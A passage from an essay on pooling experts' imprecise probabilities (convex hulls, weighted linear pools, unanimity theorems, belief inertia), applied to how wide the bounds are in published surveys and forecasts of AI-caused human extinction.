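Here λ is a list of weights, one for each expert, and Λ is a closed, convex set of such lists. If Λ contains a single list and each expert has one probability function, C₀ is a linear pool. If Λ contains every list, C₀ is the hull. Crès and colleagues call including every list "a little extreme". If nine experts put an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1, the hull gives 0.1 to 0.4. It gives the same interval if nine say 0.1 and one says 0.4. A smaller Λ lets the official account for how many experts hold each view.

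They read Λ either as a set of weights for averaging the experts' beliefs or as a set of probabilities about which expert is right. Λ may reflect both what the official knows about the experts' reliability and how much she dislikes uncertainty, so two officials with the same reports and information can choose different sets of weights.

Their condition, Expert Uncertainty Aversion, is stronger than unanimity. If every expert values f at least as highly as a given weighted average of their values for other options, the official must do the same with her values and the same weights. The difference matters when the experts themselves have sets of priors. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of at least one half, and another gives it at most one half. An official who adopts exactly one half, the only value they both allow, satisfies unanimity but is more certain than either expert.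 Expert Uncertainty Aversion rules out her choice, because each expert's values for a bet on the event and a bet against it average 0.25, while she values each bet at 0.5.

The stronger condition adds nothing when each expert has a single probability function. Such an expert values a blend of options at the options' average value. So if every expert values f at least as highly as that average, unanimity requires the official to rank f at least as high as the blend. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, she values the blend at least as highly as the average of her own values for the options, so she must value f at least that highly too.

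### One rule for every panel

Crès and colleagues start from one panel with fixed opinions, so Λ need not be unique. If all the experts agree, for example, any weights give the same result. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, looks for a rule that an official could apply to whatever opinions her experts have. He adds a condition called weak independence, which requires her value for an option to depend only on the experts' values for that option. If there are at least three states, a rule satisfies unanimity and weak independence exactly when it applies one fixed Λ to every possible profile of opinions, and this Λ is unique. Hill doesn't need Expert Uncertainty Aversion, even for experts with sets of priors.

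An official who follows Hill's conditions has to set the weights before the experts report. If she gives an expert less weight because his answer looks extreme, she breaks one of the two conditions.

The requirement of three states matters for surveys that ask only whether a catastrophe will happen, because they have just two states. Hill describes another rule that satisfies both conditions in that case. When each expert gives a single probability, the rule returns the midpoint between the lowest and highest reports. With reports of 1%, 5% and 60%, the midpoint is 30.5%. No fixed list of weights produces this rule, because it gives half the weight to the lowest report and half to the highest, whichever experts made them.

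Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, allow individuals to differ in both utilities and probabilities, while society uses maxmin expected utility. They show that two Pareto-type conditions hold if and only if society's utility is a weighted average of individual utilities and its set of priors contains only weighted averages of individual priors. As in the other theorems, the condition on priors is an outer limit, so a society can satisfy it with a single average of its members' priors.

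### What would force the whole hull

A condition other than unanimity must require the official to keep every expert's probability function. Alon and Gayer also consider the case in which society rules out no individual belief. Under maxmin expected utility, the set of priors is closed and convex, so if it contains every expert's function, it also contains all their mixtures. Unanimity excludes any other function, so the set is the convex hull.

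The requirement is easiest to assess as a rule for choosing between an uncertain option and a sure amount. Under unanimity, the official takes the uncertain option if every expert would. Using the hull commits her to taking it only if every expert would, which gives each expert a veto. If her set left out one expert's probability function, she would value some option above a sure amount while that expert valued it below that amount.

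Elkin's No Regrets criterion would give this result if he extended it from tickets on single events to all options. Peterson's ecumenical principle, under which officials should consider every expert view, could also support it. But an official can consider a view without giving its holder a veto. If she gives every expert a weight of at least 10%, she has considered them all, yet when their probabilities for a catastrophe differ, her range excludes the lowest and the highest.

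Stewart and Ojea Quintana's theorem about compromise formulas could support Levi's case for admitting mixtures. According to the theorem, when there are at least three mutually exclusive events, the hull contains exactly the compromises that formulas can produce if they set each event's probability using only the experts' probabilities for that event.

The theorem alone doesn't justify admitting every weighting. Each formula is a linear pool with its own weights, so admitting every formula means admitting every weighting. The theorem shows that the convex hull contains every result these formulas can give, but the official still needs a reason to keep them all. Stewart and Ojea Quintana count a "dictatorship", a pool with all the weight on one expert, among the linear pools. It meets the formal conditions, but it is hardly a compromise. An official who knows nothing about the experts' relative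 reliability may have no grounds for excluding it, but one who is confident that no expert deserves 95% of the weight does, and excluding it is consistent with the theorem.

### Between one weighting and all of them

Suppose three experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 60%. Equal weights give 22%. If the official lets each weight differ from one third by up to 0.1, the weighted average ranges from 16%, with weights of 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233, to 28%, with the first and last weights swapped. The convex hull, which allows every weighting, runs from 1% to 60%.

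Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, control the size of Λ with a single number, b. They admit a list of weights for N experts if its distance from equal weights is at most b:

√[(λ₁ − 1/N)² + … + (λ_N − 1/N)²] ≤ b.

The official admits only equal weights at b = 0 and every list of weights at b = √((N − 1)/N), which is about 0.82 for three experts. The table compares several values of b for expert reports of 1%, 5% and 60%.

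| Lists of weights admitted | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Distance b of at most 0.1 | 17.3% | 26.7% |
| Every weight within 0.1 of one third | 16.1% | 27.9% |
| Distance b of at most 0.4 | 3.3% | 40.7% |
| Every weight at least 0.1 | 7.3% | 48.6% |
| All lists | 1% | 60% |

Every row satisfies unanimity. The number b also caps the total weight of any m of the N experts at m/N + b√(m(N − m)/N), or at 1 if that is smaller. In a panel of 14 with b = 0.25, one expert can get up to 31% of the weight and any seven up to 97%.

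Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied their method to a survey from 2010 and 2011, in which 16 European experts estimated the cost of solar electricity in 2030 under three levels of EU research spending. They dropped two experts whose answers violated the laws of probability. They then used an economic model to turn the remaining 14 experts' cost estimates into expected benefits for the EU, net of research costs. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

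| Research spending | Equal weights | Worst in the hull | Best in the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.36 | −3.67 | 22.7 |
| 50% higher | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| 100% higher | about 20 | −7.35 | 70.9 |

The worst case at each spending level is the cost of the research, because at least one expert saw practically no chance of a benefit at that level. An official who used the whole hull with maxmin expected utility would therefore choose the cheapest programme, whatever the other 13 experts thought. Athanassoglou and Bosetti used the Hurwicz rule and varied its caution parameter α and the limit b. Doubling the spending was best for nearly all combinations of the two. Leaving it unchanged was best only when both were very high, and the 50% increase was never best.

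This is reassuring for solar research, where the choice of weights mattered little until the official came close to admitting every weighting. But this result depended on who was on the panel. When Athanassoglou and Bosetti used only three experts whose views differed sharply from those of the rest, doubling the spending was never the best option.

In the shelter example, the government builds shelters under maxmin only if its set allows expert B a weight of more than 75%. With 75% on B and 25% on C, building and not building are both worth −0.97. All the experts agree that extinction has a probability of at least 1%, but nothing they agree on determines whether B's weight may exceed 75%.

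A small Λ can exclude the correct opinion. Athanassoglou and Bosetti credit a referee with an example in which one expert says the water in a container is freezing, another says it is boiling, and one of them must be right. A small b admits only opinions on which the water is probably tepid. Athanassoglou and Bosetti reply that the official should then raise b to about 0.71, which for two experts admits every weighting, or use a different method. The range of 16% to 28% has the same fault if one of the three reports comes from the only correct model of the danger, because it excludes all three reports.

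They don't think there is a single correct b, and they suggest repeating the analysis over a reasonable range of values. Readers who reject ambiguity aversion can treat this as a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the recommendation changes with the weights. If it does, the official knows she needs to think harder about the weights. The hull gives her only the final result of that analysis, the one that admits every weighting.

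### Agreement for opposite reasons

All of these theorems use some version of unanimity, and some philosophers and economists doubt that unanimity deserves so much authority. *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) describes an example by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each wants to win and expects to. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −2, and not fighting is worth 0. If each gives himself a 90% chance of winning, each has an expected utility of 0.7 from the duel. But for any single probability that the first man wins, the two men's expected utilities add up to −1. They agree to fight only because their beliefs contradict each other, and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler conclude that society need not endorse their agreement.

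Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity. According to Bommier and colleagues, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argues that society need not follow a unanimous opinion if people disagree about the considerations behind it. On this view, unanimity could be spurious even among experts who want the same thing.

Bommier and colleagues describe a chief executive considering a project that returns 10 in a good state, 0 in a neutral state and −10 in a bad state. One expert is certain of the neutral state. The other rules it out and thinks the good and bad states equally likely. The project's expected value is 0, the same as doing nothing, under either expert's probabilities and every mixture of the two. An executive who uses the hull must therefore be indifferent, but Bommier and colleagues think she may reasonably be wary. The first expert could be right that the project can't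 make a profit, and the second could be right that a loss is likely.

For each possible outcome, their alternative averages the experts' probabilities that an option will do at least that well, giving more weight to the lower probability. Suppose each expert's weight can range from 0.25 to 0.75. The experts' probabilities that the project will return at least 0 are 1 and 0.5, so the most cautious average is 0.625. Their probabilities that it will return 10 are 0 and 0.5, so the most cautious average is 0.125. The executive then acts as if the project had a 37.5% chance of losing 10, a 50% chance of returning nothing and a 12.5% chance of gaining 10, which makes it worth −2.5. Her distribution is outside the hull because every distribution in the hull makes a gain and a loss equally likely.

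This caution will sometimes lead her to reject what every expert advises. If the project returned 0.1 more in every state, both experts would recommend it, but she would still value it at −2.4. Bommier and colleagues keep a weaker form of unanimity, under which she must prefer one option to another if every expert thinks the first is at least as likely to reach each level of outcome.

Whether the experts' agreement justifies admitting every weighting depends on how the experts might be wrong. If one of them has the right model, the official can safely follow unanimous advice, because it is good advice whichever expert is right. Crès and colleagues have this situation in mind when they interpret the weights as probabilities about who has "access to the truth". If the truth might instead combine dangers from two models, the experts' agreement is weaker evidence, and there is less reason to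 keep the set inside the hull. This possibility is hard to dismiss for a catastrophe that could result from several dangers at once.

Another response is to apply the unanimity condition only where the experts' beliefs agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose this, and Crès and colleagues note that under certain assumptions it still makes society's probability a weighted average of individual ones. But the result depends on the exact restriction. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) apply a Pareto condition only to sequences of options for which people come ever closer to agreeing about the probabilities of the relevant events. They find that society must still use a weighted sum of individual utilities, but that the condition does not constrain how society's beliefs relate to individual ones. An official who accepts only this condition need not use probabilities inside the hull.

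### Experts who also differ in their values

Experts may disagree both about how likely civilisational collapse and extinction are and about how bad collapse would be compared with extinction. In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) consider two people who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, and ask whether a compromise between them can maximise expected utility and also respect their shared preferences. Under a weak Pareto condition, only the two people's own preferences can do both, and stronger Pareto conditions rule out even those.

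A short calculation shows why. Measure everyone's utility from some fixed outcome that counts as 0. Unanimity makes the compromise's value for each option a weighted sum of the two people's values, with weights a and b. Applied to an option that gives outcome x in state s and the fixed outcome otherwise, and to one that gives x in every state, this means

p(s)·[a·u₁(x) + b·u₂(x)] = a·p₁(s)·u₁(x) + b·p₂(s)·u₂(x).

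If u₁ and u₂ are not proportional, the equation can hold for every x only if a·p(s) = a·p₁(s) and b·p(s) = b·p₂(s). Then either one weight is zero, so that one person dictates, or the two probabilities are the same. If the utilities are identical, the equation makes p a weighted average of p₁ and p₂, which is the linear pool. The theorems about the hull therefore depend heavily on assuming a shared utility function.

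A sequel by the same three authors, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, allows the value of a prize to depend on the state in which someone receives it, as the value of a shelter does. This makes compromises possible, but only under very restrictive conditions.

Levi (2012), in *Pareto unanimity and consensus*, describes the argument's central claim as the view that a consensus ought to preserve every comparison that all parties make. His own account of consensus offers a way to resist this claim, because it has the parties keep the judgments they share and suspend judgment on the rest. The two men in the duel have different probabilities and different utilities, and their shared preference for fighting results from both differences. Someone who suspends judgment about the probabilities and the utilities separately must also consider the first man's utilities together with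 the second man's credence. That combination makes the duel worth −1.7, so she can refuse to endorse it.

But the two men also share a preference, so Levi's approach needs a reason to treat beliefs and values as more basic than the choices they lead to. There is a fairly good reason in this case, since the men would stop agreeing if either learned that the other was right about the odds.

An official who consults experts on a catastrophe can avoid the impossibility result by asking them only for probabilities and supplying the utilities herself. If she asks which policy they favour, they may agree in the way the two duellists did. Asking only for probabilities doesn't remove the chief executive's difficulty, because her two experts already shared her objective.

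## How far can one outlying expert widen the set?

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the experts' probabilities, including those that give one expert all the weight, so a single outlying expert can set the upper or lower bound. Suppose 99 experts give probabilities of catastrophe ranging from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5%, and a hundredth expert gives 99%. Adding the hundredth expert raises the mean to only 5.9% and moves the median at most halfway to the next-highest estimate, but it raises the upper probability from 10% to 99%.

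One outlying expert can barely move the mean of a large panel but can move its bounds a long way. If n experts have a mean of m and a newcomer reports x, the mean changes by (x − m)/(n + 1), which is less than one percentage point here. The upper probability becomes the larger of x and its old value, however large n is. By contrast, 51 of the 100 experts would have to report 99% before the median reached 99%.

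Agreement among experts doesn't narrow the set either, since a hundred experts at 5% affect it no more than one does. In the example, the official would get the same range if she kept only one report at 1% and the one at 99%.

When there are more than two outcomes, an expert can widen the set without reporting an extreme probability for any event. Suppose a fourth expert joins A, B and C with the probability function (0.10, 0.30, 0.60), which lies outside their hull. The bounds on every event's probability stay the same, but in the shelter example the lowest expected utility of not building falls from −1.10 to −1.30. An analyst who looks for outliers one event at a time will miss this expert.

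Elkin and Pettigrew think that sets of this kind include too much in some cases. In one case, which comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, her colleague Harry denies that 2 + 2 = 4. If they pool their credences by taking the hull, Harry's credence of zero counts as much as her certainty. In the other case, an expert with radically unsupported views stretches the group's range to something like 0.01 to 0.99. Leaving out the mixtures wouldn't help in either case.

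### Larger panels give wider bounds

An expert doesn't have to be unreasonable to widen the range. Suppose the experts are independent draws from one continuous distribution of opinion, so that two reports are never exactly equal. Among n + 1 experts, each is equally likely to have the highest report, and each is equally likely to have the lowest. The last one to answer therefore has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the highest and the same probability of being the lowest. She can't be both, so she widens the range with probability

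2/(n + 1).

She falls inside the existing range with probability 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1). This is also the share of the population's opinions that the range of n experts covers on average, because the chance that a new draw falls inside a given range is the share of opinions inside it.

Neither formula depends on the shape of the distribution, but the width of the range in percentage points does. The last column of the table assumes that the experts' log-odds are normally distributed around a probability of 5%, with about two thirds of the experts between 1.2% and 19%. It gives the median lowest and median highest reports. The largest panel, 2,778, is the number of respondents to one large survey of AI researchers.

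| Experts | Chance that the next one widens the range | Average share of opinions covered | Average number of widenings so far | Typical range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 81.8% | 3.9 | 0.6% to 33% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 8.4 | 0.13% to 68% |
| 2,778 | 0.07% | 99.93% | 15.0 | 0.03% to 91% |

The spread of opinion is the same in all three rows. Two teams could survey the same community, one with 10 respondents and the other with 2,778, and publish upper probabilities of about 33% and 91% only because one surveyed more people. Adding respondents makes the mean more reliable, since its standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it can never narrow the range.

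Most of the growth comes from rare views. If one expert in a thousand gives the catastrophe more than 90%, a panel of 10 has a 1% chance of including such an expert, a panel of 100 has a 10% chance, and a panel of 2,778 has a 94% chance. The largest panel gives a better picture of the spread of opinion, but the official wanted to know about the catastrophe, and her bounds would widen even if none of the extra respondents had any evidence that the first ten lacked.

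Real surveys don't meet the assumptions exactly. Respondents round their answers, so a newcomer often ties with the current extreme instead of passing it, which makes 2/(n + 1) an upper bound on her chance of widening the range. But if the organisers survey a field's central figures first and its critics afterwards, later respondents will widen the range more often than the formula predicts.

### Reports of exactly 0 or 1

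In principle, evidence can undo what an outlier does to the bounds. If everyone agrees about what the evidence means, Bayes' rule for a single credence p reduces to

p\* = Lp / (Lp + 1 − p),

where L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if it isn't. But if p is 0, p\* is 0 for every finite L, and if p is 1, p\* is 1 for every L above 0. An expert who reports exactly 0 or exactly 1 never moves.

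A hull that contains both reports has vacuous bounds, and updating doesn't narrow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the short proof. As p goes from 0 to 1, p\* also goes continuously from 0 to 1, so the updated set includes every value that the old one did. Individual members still change. With L = 100, a member that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.99, but another that starts at about 0.01 ends at 0.5 and takes its place. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Harry and his colleague would have this problem however much they counted.

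In a survey, reports of 0.001 and 0.999 look almost the same as reports of 0 and 1, but updating on evidence moves only 0.001 and 0.999. The table gives the lower probability for three pairs of extreme reports as independent pieces of evidence arrive, each twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The upper probability rises, or stays at 1 if it started there.

| Pieces of evidence | Reports of 0 and 1 | Reports of 0.001 and 0.999 | Reports of 0.01 and 0.99 |
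|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

Walley accepts the first column. In a passage that the encyclopedia quotes, he calls vacuous models trivial and says they suit complete ignorance but have little practical use, whereas priors close to vacuous can lead to reasonable conclusions. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to spreading a credence over the whole interval from 0 to 1 even when there is no relevant evidence, partly because doing so makes inductive learning impossible in certain cases. Changing the updating rule does not always solve this problem. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* shows that neither the generalized Bayes rule used here nor the geometric rule can update without prior information, however strong the evidence is.

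Belief inertia can be much more widespread if the set of priors comes from a person's evidence and not from a list of experts. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, considers someone who admits every credence function compatible with what she knows. When she knows little, the set is so large that the range of her credences can stay the same no matter how much evidence she gets. Vallinder argues that this would affect almost all of her beliefs, and that she can escape it only by choosing her starting set largely subjectively. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, raises the worry that inertia can make a person's opinion depend on whether she became aware of new possibilities before or after she got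 her evidence.

The hull avoids the general form of the problem, because if finitely many experts all report probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, enough evidence will move the lowest one. Larger panels need more evidence. In the bell-curve example, lifting the lower probability to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 for a panel of 10 and about 3,500 for a panel of 2,778. But a single expert at 0 keeps the lower probability at 0 permanently. Walley and Rinard advise against vacuous priors, but an official who uses the hull can't follow that advice once one expert reports 0 and another reports 1, because the hull is then vacuous. The theorem about converging opinions that Stewart and Nielsen restate doesn't help her, because it applies only if the experts agree about which events have probability zero.

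There is one exception. Suppose the expert who reports 0 is also certain that some warning sign will never appear, and then it does. Bayes' rule can't update her probabilities, because it would have to divide by zero. Vallinder lists three ways to handle this: discard her probability function, require from the start that functions give zero only to things their holder considers impossible, or treat conditional probability as basic, so that no division is needed. If the official discards the function, the official's lower probability can rise. But an expert who also reports 0 and thought the sign merely unlikely stays in the set, so the rule removes the expert who made the bolder prediction and keeps the more guarded one. An expert who was certain of a catastrophe by 2100 will drop out in 2101 if none has happened, which is too late for the decision.

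Many of these zeros may not express certainty. Someone whose credence is 0.2% may write 0 on a form that asks for a whole percentage, and someone at 99.7% may write 100. In a panel of 100, each rounding changes the mean by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, but together they fix the bounds at 0% and 100%, whatever evidence arrives later.

An analyst can fix answers of 0 by replacing them with a small positive number, but she has to choose the number. A report of 0 could stand for 0.4% or for 0.001%. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the first becomes 80% and the second 1%. The choice barely changes the published range today, but it can determine the lower probability for years afterwards. A survey that let people answer "one in 10,000" would leave less to the analyst's judgment.

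### Should more opinions add precision?

In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, the decision analyst Nau (1999) objects to any rule that combines experts' probability ranges by taking their union. He says the union can only grow as more experts join and reflects only the least informative opinions, whereas a larger pool should at least be able to give a more precise answer. Suppose one expert, after years of study, puts the probability of a catastrophe between 4% and 6%, and another admits that she has no idea and gives 0% to 100%. The union is 0% to 100%, so the first expert's estimate has no effect on it. Stewart and Ojea Quintana suggest extending their own rule to experts who give ranges by taking the hull of the union, which here is also 0% to 100%.

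Nau doesn't recommend the intersection either. It would be 4% to 6% here, but it can only shrink as more experts are added, and it is empty if one expert says 1% to 3% and another says 5% to 8%. He expects a large pool to converge on something like an average. He also objects that neither rule lets anyone give more weight to better-informed experts.

In one of Nau's alternatives, each expert gives several pairs of lower and upper probabilities and the share of her betting money that she would risk at each. She will risk more at odds that favour her more, so wider bounds carry greater confidence. For each expert, Nau draws a curve over the probabilities that an opponent offered these bets might assign to the event. The curve is 1 where the opponent sees no bet worth taking, and lower where the opponent expects to win more. The group's curve is the average of the experts' curves, weighted by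 the money each has to stake.

This averaging limits what an outlier can do. Suppose 99 experts each stake everything on 5%, and one stakes the same amount on 99%. The group's curve has a height of 0.99 at 5% and 0.02 at 99%, whereas the hull admits both figures without ranking them. Contradictions between experts also do less damage under Nau's method than under the intersection. In his example, one expert gives an upper probability of 0.4 and another a lower probability of 0.5. The combined curve peaks at 0.95, so the opponent can make a sure profit of only 5% of the total stake. Somebody must decide how much money each expert has, and an official who wants a set of priors must also decide how low the curve can fall before a probability is excluded.

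Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply to Nau that if pooling aims to find common ground, we should expect more uncertainty as the group grows, because the more opinions people try to reconcile, the less they have in common. They agree that a group can become more certain, but only through inquiry, because updating on evidence has well-understood foundations as a form of learning and averaging opinions doesn't. A group may also decide not to seek consensus with certain people, but Stewart and Ojea Quintana treat that as a separate question from how to represent the consensus of those it includes. A member who knows she is poorly informed can adjust her own probabilities before pooling.

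The reply is convincing if a hundred scientists want a starting point that none of them disputes, since the one who says 99% has as much right to object as anyone else. But the official wants to act on what the experts know, so she can treat their opinions as evidence about the catastrophe. Stewart and Ojea Quintana distinguish this from seeking consensus, and they say that an outsider who thinks some experts are less informed than others should allow for that in the likelihoods she attaches to their opinions. This amounts to conceding that Nau's expectation is right for the official, because if the reports are evidence, more of them should be able to make her more certain.

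Suppose the official treats the experts' reports as evidence, and thinks each expert has a 10% chance of giving a probability above 50% if the catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. One such report, taken alone, doubles the odds of catastrophe. If she also hears from 99 experts who give lower probabilities, and the experts' errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is 2 × (0.90/0.95)⁹⁹, or about 0.0095, so the hundred reports together are strong evidence against the catastrophe. If the other 99 have all read the same papers and amount to only about five independent opinions, the ratio is about 1.5, and the reports together are mild evidence for it. The hull gives her an upper probability of 99% in both cases.

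The outlier may still be right, perhaps because she has noticed a danger that the others missed, and a cautious official will not want to lose her warning in an average. That is a reason to ask for her argument rather than rely on the hull, which gives the same upper probability whether she has an excellent argument or none, and whether she believes her figure or chose it for effect.

The usual remedy is to trim the reports, for instance by dropping the highest and lowest 5% before taking the hull, or to limit the weight any expert can have, but both methods give up the principle that every expert's view counts. Trimming would bring the upper probability in the first example back to 10% or less. It would also stop the set from growing steadily with the size of the panel, since the bounds would settle near the 5th and 95th percentiles of opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew are uneasy about excluding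 people entirely, because a group that starts doing so may end up with a dictatorial pool, which reflects only one member's opinion. They know of proposals for weighting the members of such sets, including Nau's, but consider the best solution far from certain.

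## How wide are the bounds on AI extinction in published surveys and forecasts?

In the largest survey of AI researchers to publish its individual answers on human extinction, the convex hull of those answers runs from 0 to 1, so the bounds are vacuous. Smaller groups give somewhat narrower hulls, mostly because of who is in each group.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About half, chosen at random, gave their probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. About a quarter answered a version limited to the next 100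 years, and another quarter answered a version about humans' inability to control advanced AI causing such an outcome.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |
| Through inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |

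Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question. They range from 0% to 100%, so the hull's lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 1. Evidence that all the respondents interpret in the same way could never narrow these bounds, because updating leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged.

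The middle half of the distribution is much narrower, at 19 percentage points. The lower quartile can't be above the median of 5%, so the upper quartile must be between 19% and 24%. At least three quarters of the researchers therefore gave a probability of 24% or less, and the hull's upper probability of 100% comes from a small minority.

Some of the extreme answers may be mistakes. Another question in the survey asked how much less progress AI would have made with half the resources. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. On the extinction question, one mistaken 0% and one mistaken 100% would make the hull vacuous, because it would include every probability.

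*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes AI Impacts' 2024 repeat of the survey, which uses almost identical questions every year. Pooling the two rounds can change the median and quartiles, but the bounds stay at 0% and 100%.

### Forecasters who debated for months

Surveys collect first impressions, and experts might agree more after hearing each other's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were experts in fields related to existential risk, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading others.

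According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median expert ended with a 6% probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster ended with 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

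The spread within each group is far larger than the gap between the medians. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Among 29 AI experts, two gave figures orders of magnitude below the others, which were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. Seven people across the two groups answered exactly 0. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The hull runs from 0 to nearly 1, so it is nearly vacuous even though this panel is far smaller than the survey's.

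If the tournament's forecasters had shared a prior and held different pieces of evidence, months of discussion should have brought their forecasts closer together. The forecasts barely moved, which suggests that the forecasters disagree about how to read the evidence and that a second round of reports would reveal little private evidence.

The discussion may not have given the arguments a fair test, though. In comments on the announcement, one participant doubted that written threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may be unusual.

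The institute also found that forecasters who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear disasters. This pattern makes two catastrophes positively correlated under a mixture of the experts' distributions, even if every expert thinks they are independent. The forecasters who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That skill may be a sign of good judgment, but it doesn't prove that their extinction forecasts are more accurate.

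### Medians from a newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered separately for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

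| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An analyst can't build a hull from these medians, but the table does show a source of disagreement that can't be seen in answers to a single question about extinction. Suppose one expert held both 2100 figures and these were the only two scenarios. Her overall probability would be an average of 2% and 10%, weighted by her credence in each scenario. If she thought rapid progress 25% likely, it would be 4%. Two experts could agree on every number in the table and still report different overall probabilities because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. That disagreement is easier to settle with evidence, since everyone will know by 2030 which scenario was closer.

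### A group selected for concern

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed the leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk who were due to attend. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%.

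This hull is the only one of the three that excludes 0 and 1. Its lower probability of 5% mostly reflects who was invited, because the organisers were inviting people who work on the danger, and those who think it negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. Many AI researchers would reject 5% as a minimum, since it was the median in the 2023 survey. An official who wanted to rely on the hull's lower bound would first have to defend her choice of experts.

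Selection can have an even stronger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard that used a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The paper attributes the gap to several causes, including an audience that chose to come, a small change in the wording, and answers given in bands instead of exact numbers.

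### Where the range stops being near-vacuous

The table shows the spread of answers in each of the three groups. For the ends of the middle half of the researchers' answers and for the leaders' 5th and 95th percentiles, the published figures give only a range in which each value must lie.

| Group and event | Median | Middle half | 5th to 95th percentile | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 5% | From 0–5% to 19–24% | 0% to 70% | 0% to 100% |
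| Tournament forecasters, 2022: extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | – | 0.0001% to 37%, leaving out seven zeros | 0% to almost 100% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026: extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14% to 50% | From 5–14% to 70–95% | 5% to 95% |

A range is near-vacuous here if it covers more than 90 of the 100 percentage points. The researchers' full range is vacuous, but their middle 90% covers 70 points, so the range stops being near-vacuous after dropping at most about 66 respondents from each end. The middle half covers about 19 points. The leaders' full range covers exactly 90 points, so it is borderline even with every respondent included.

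However, trimming narrows the bounds only at the top. The 5th percentile of the researchers' answers is 0%, so at least about 66 of them answered 0% or something that rounds to it. An analyst who drops the lowest and highest 5% of answers still has a lower probability of 0, or negligibly above it. To raise it, she would have to discard more of the low answers, which is harder to justify than removing one eccentric answer because a sizeable group holds that view.

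A narrow range can also be misleading. Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation five times as large. An official who treated the models as experts and trimmed 5% of the answers from each end would get much tighter bounds than any human group provides. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk considers the answers unlikely to be independent judgments. He warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

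### What percentages hide at the low end

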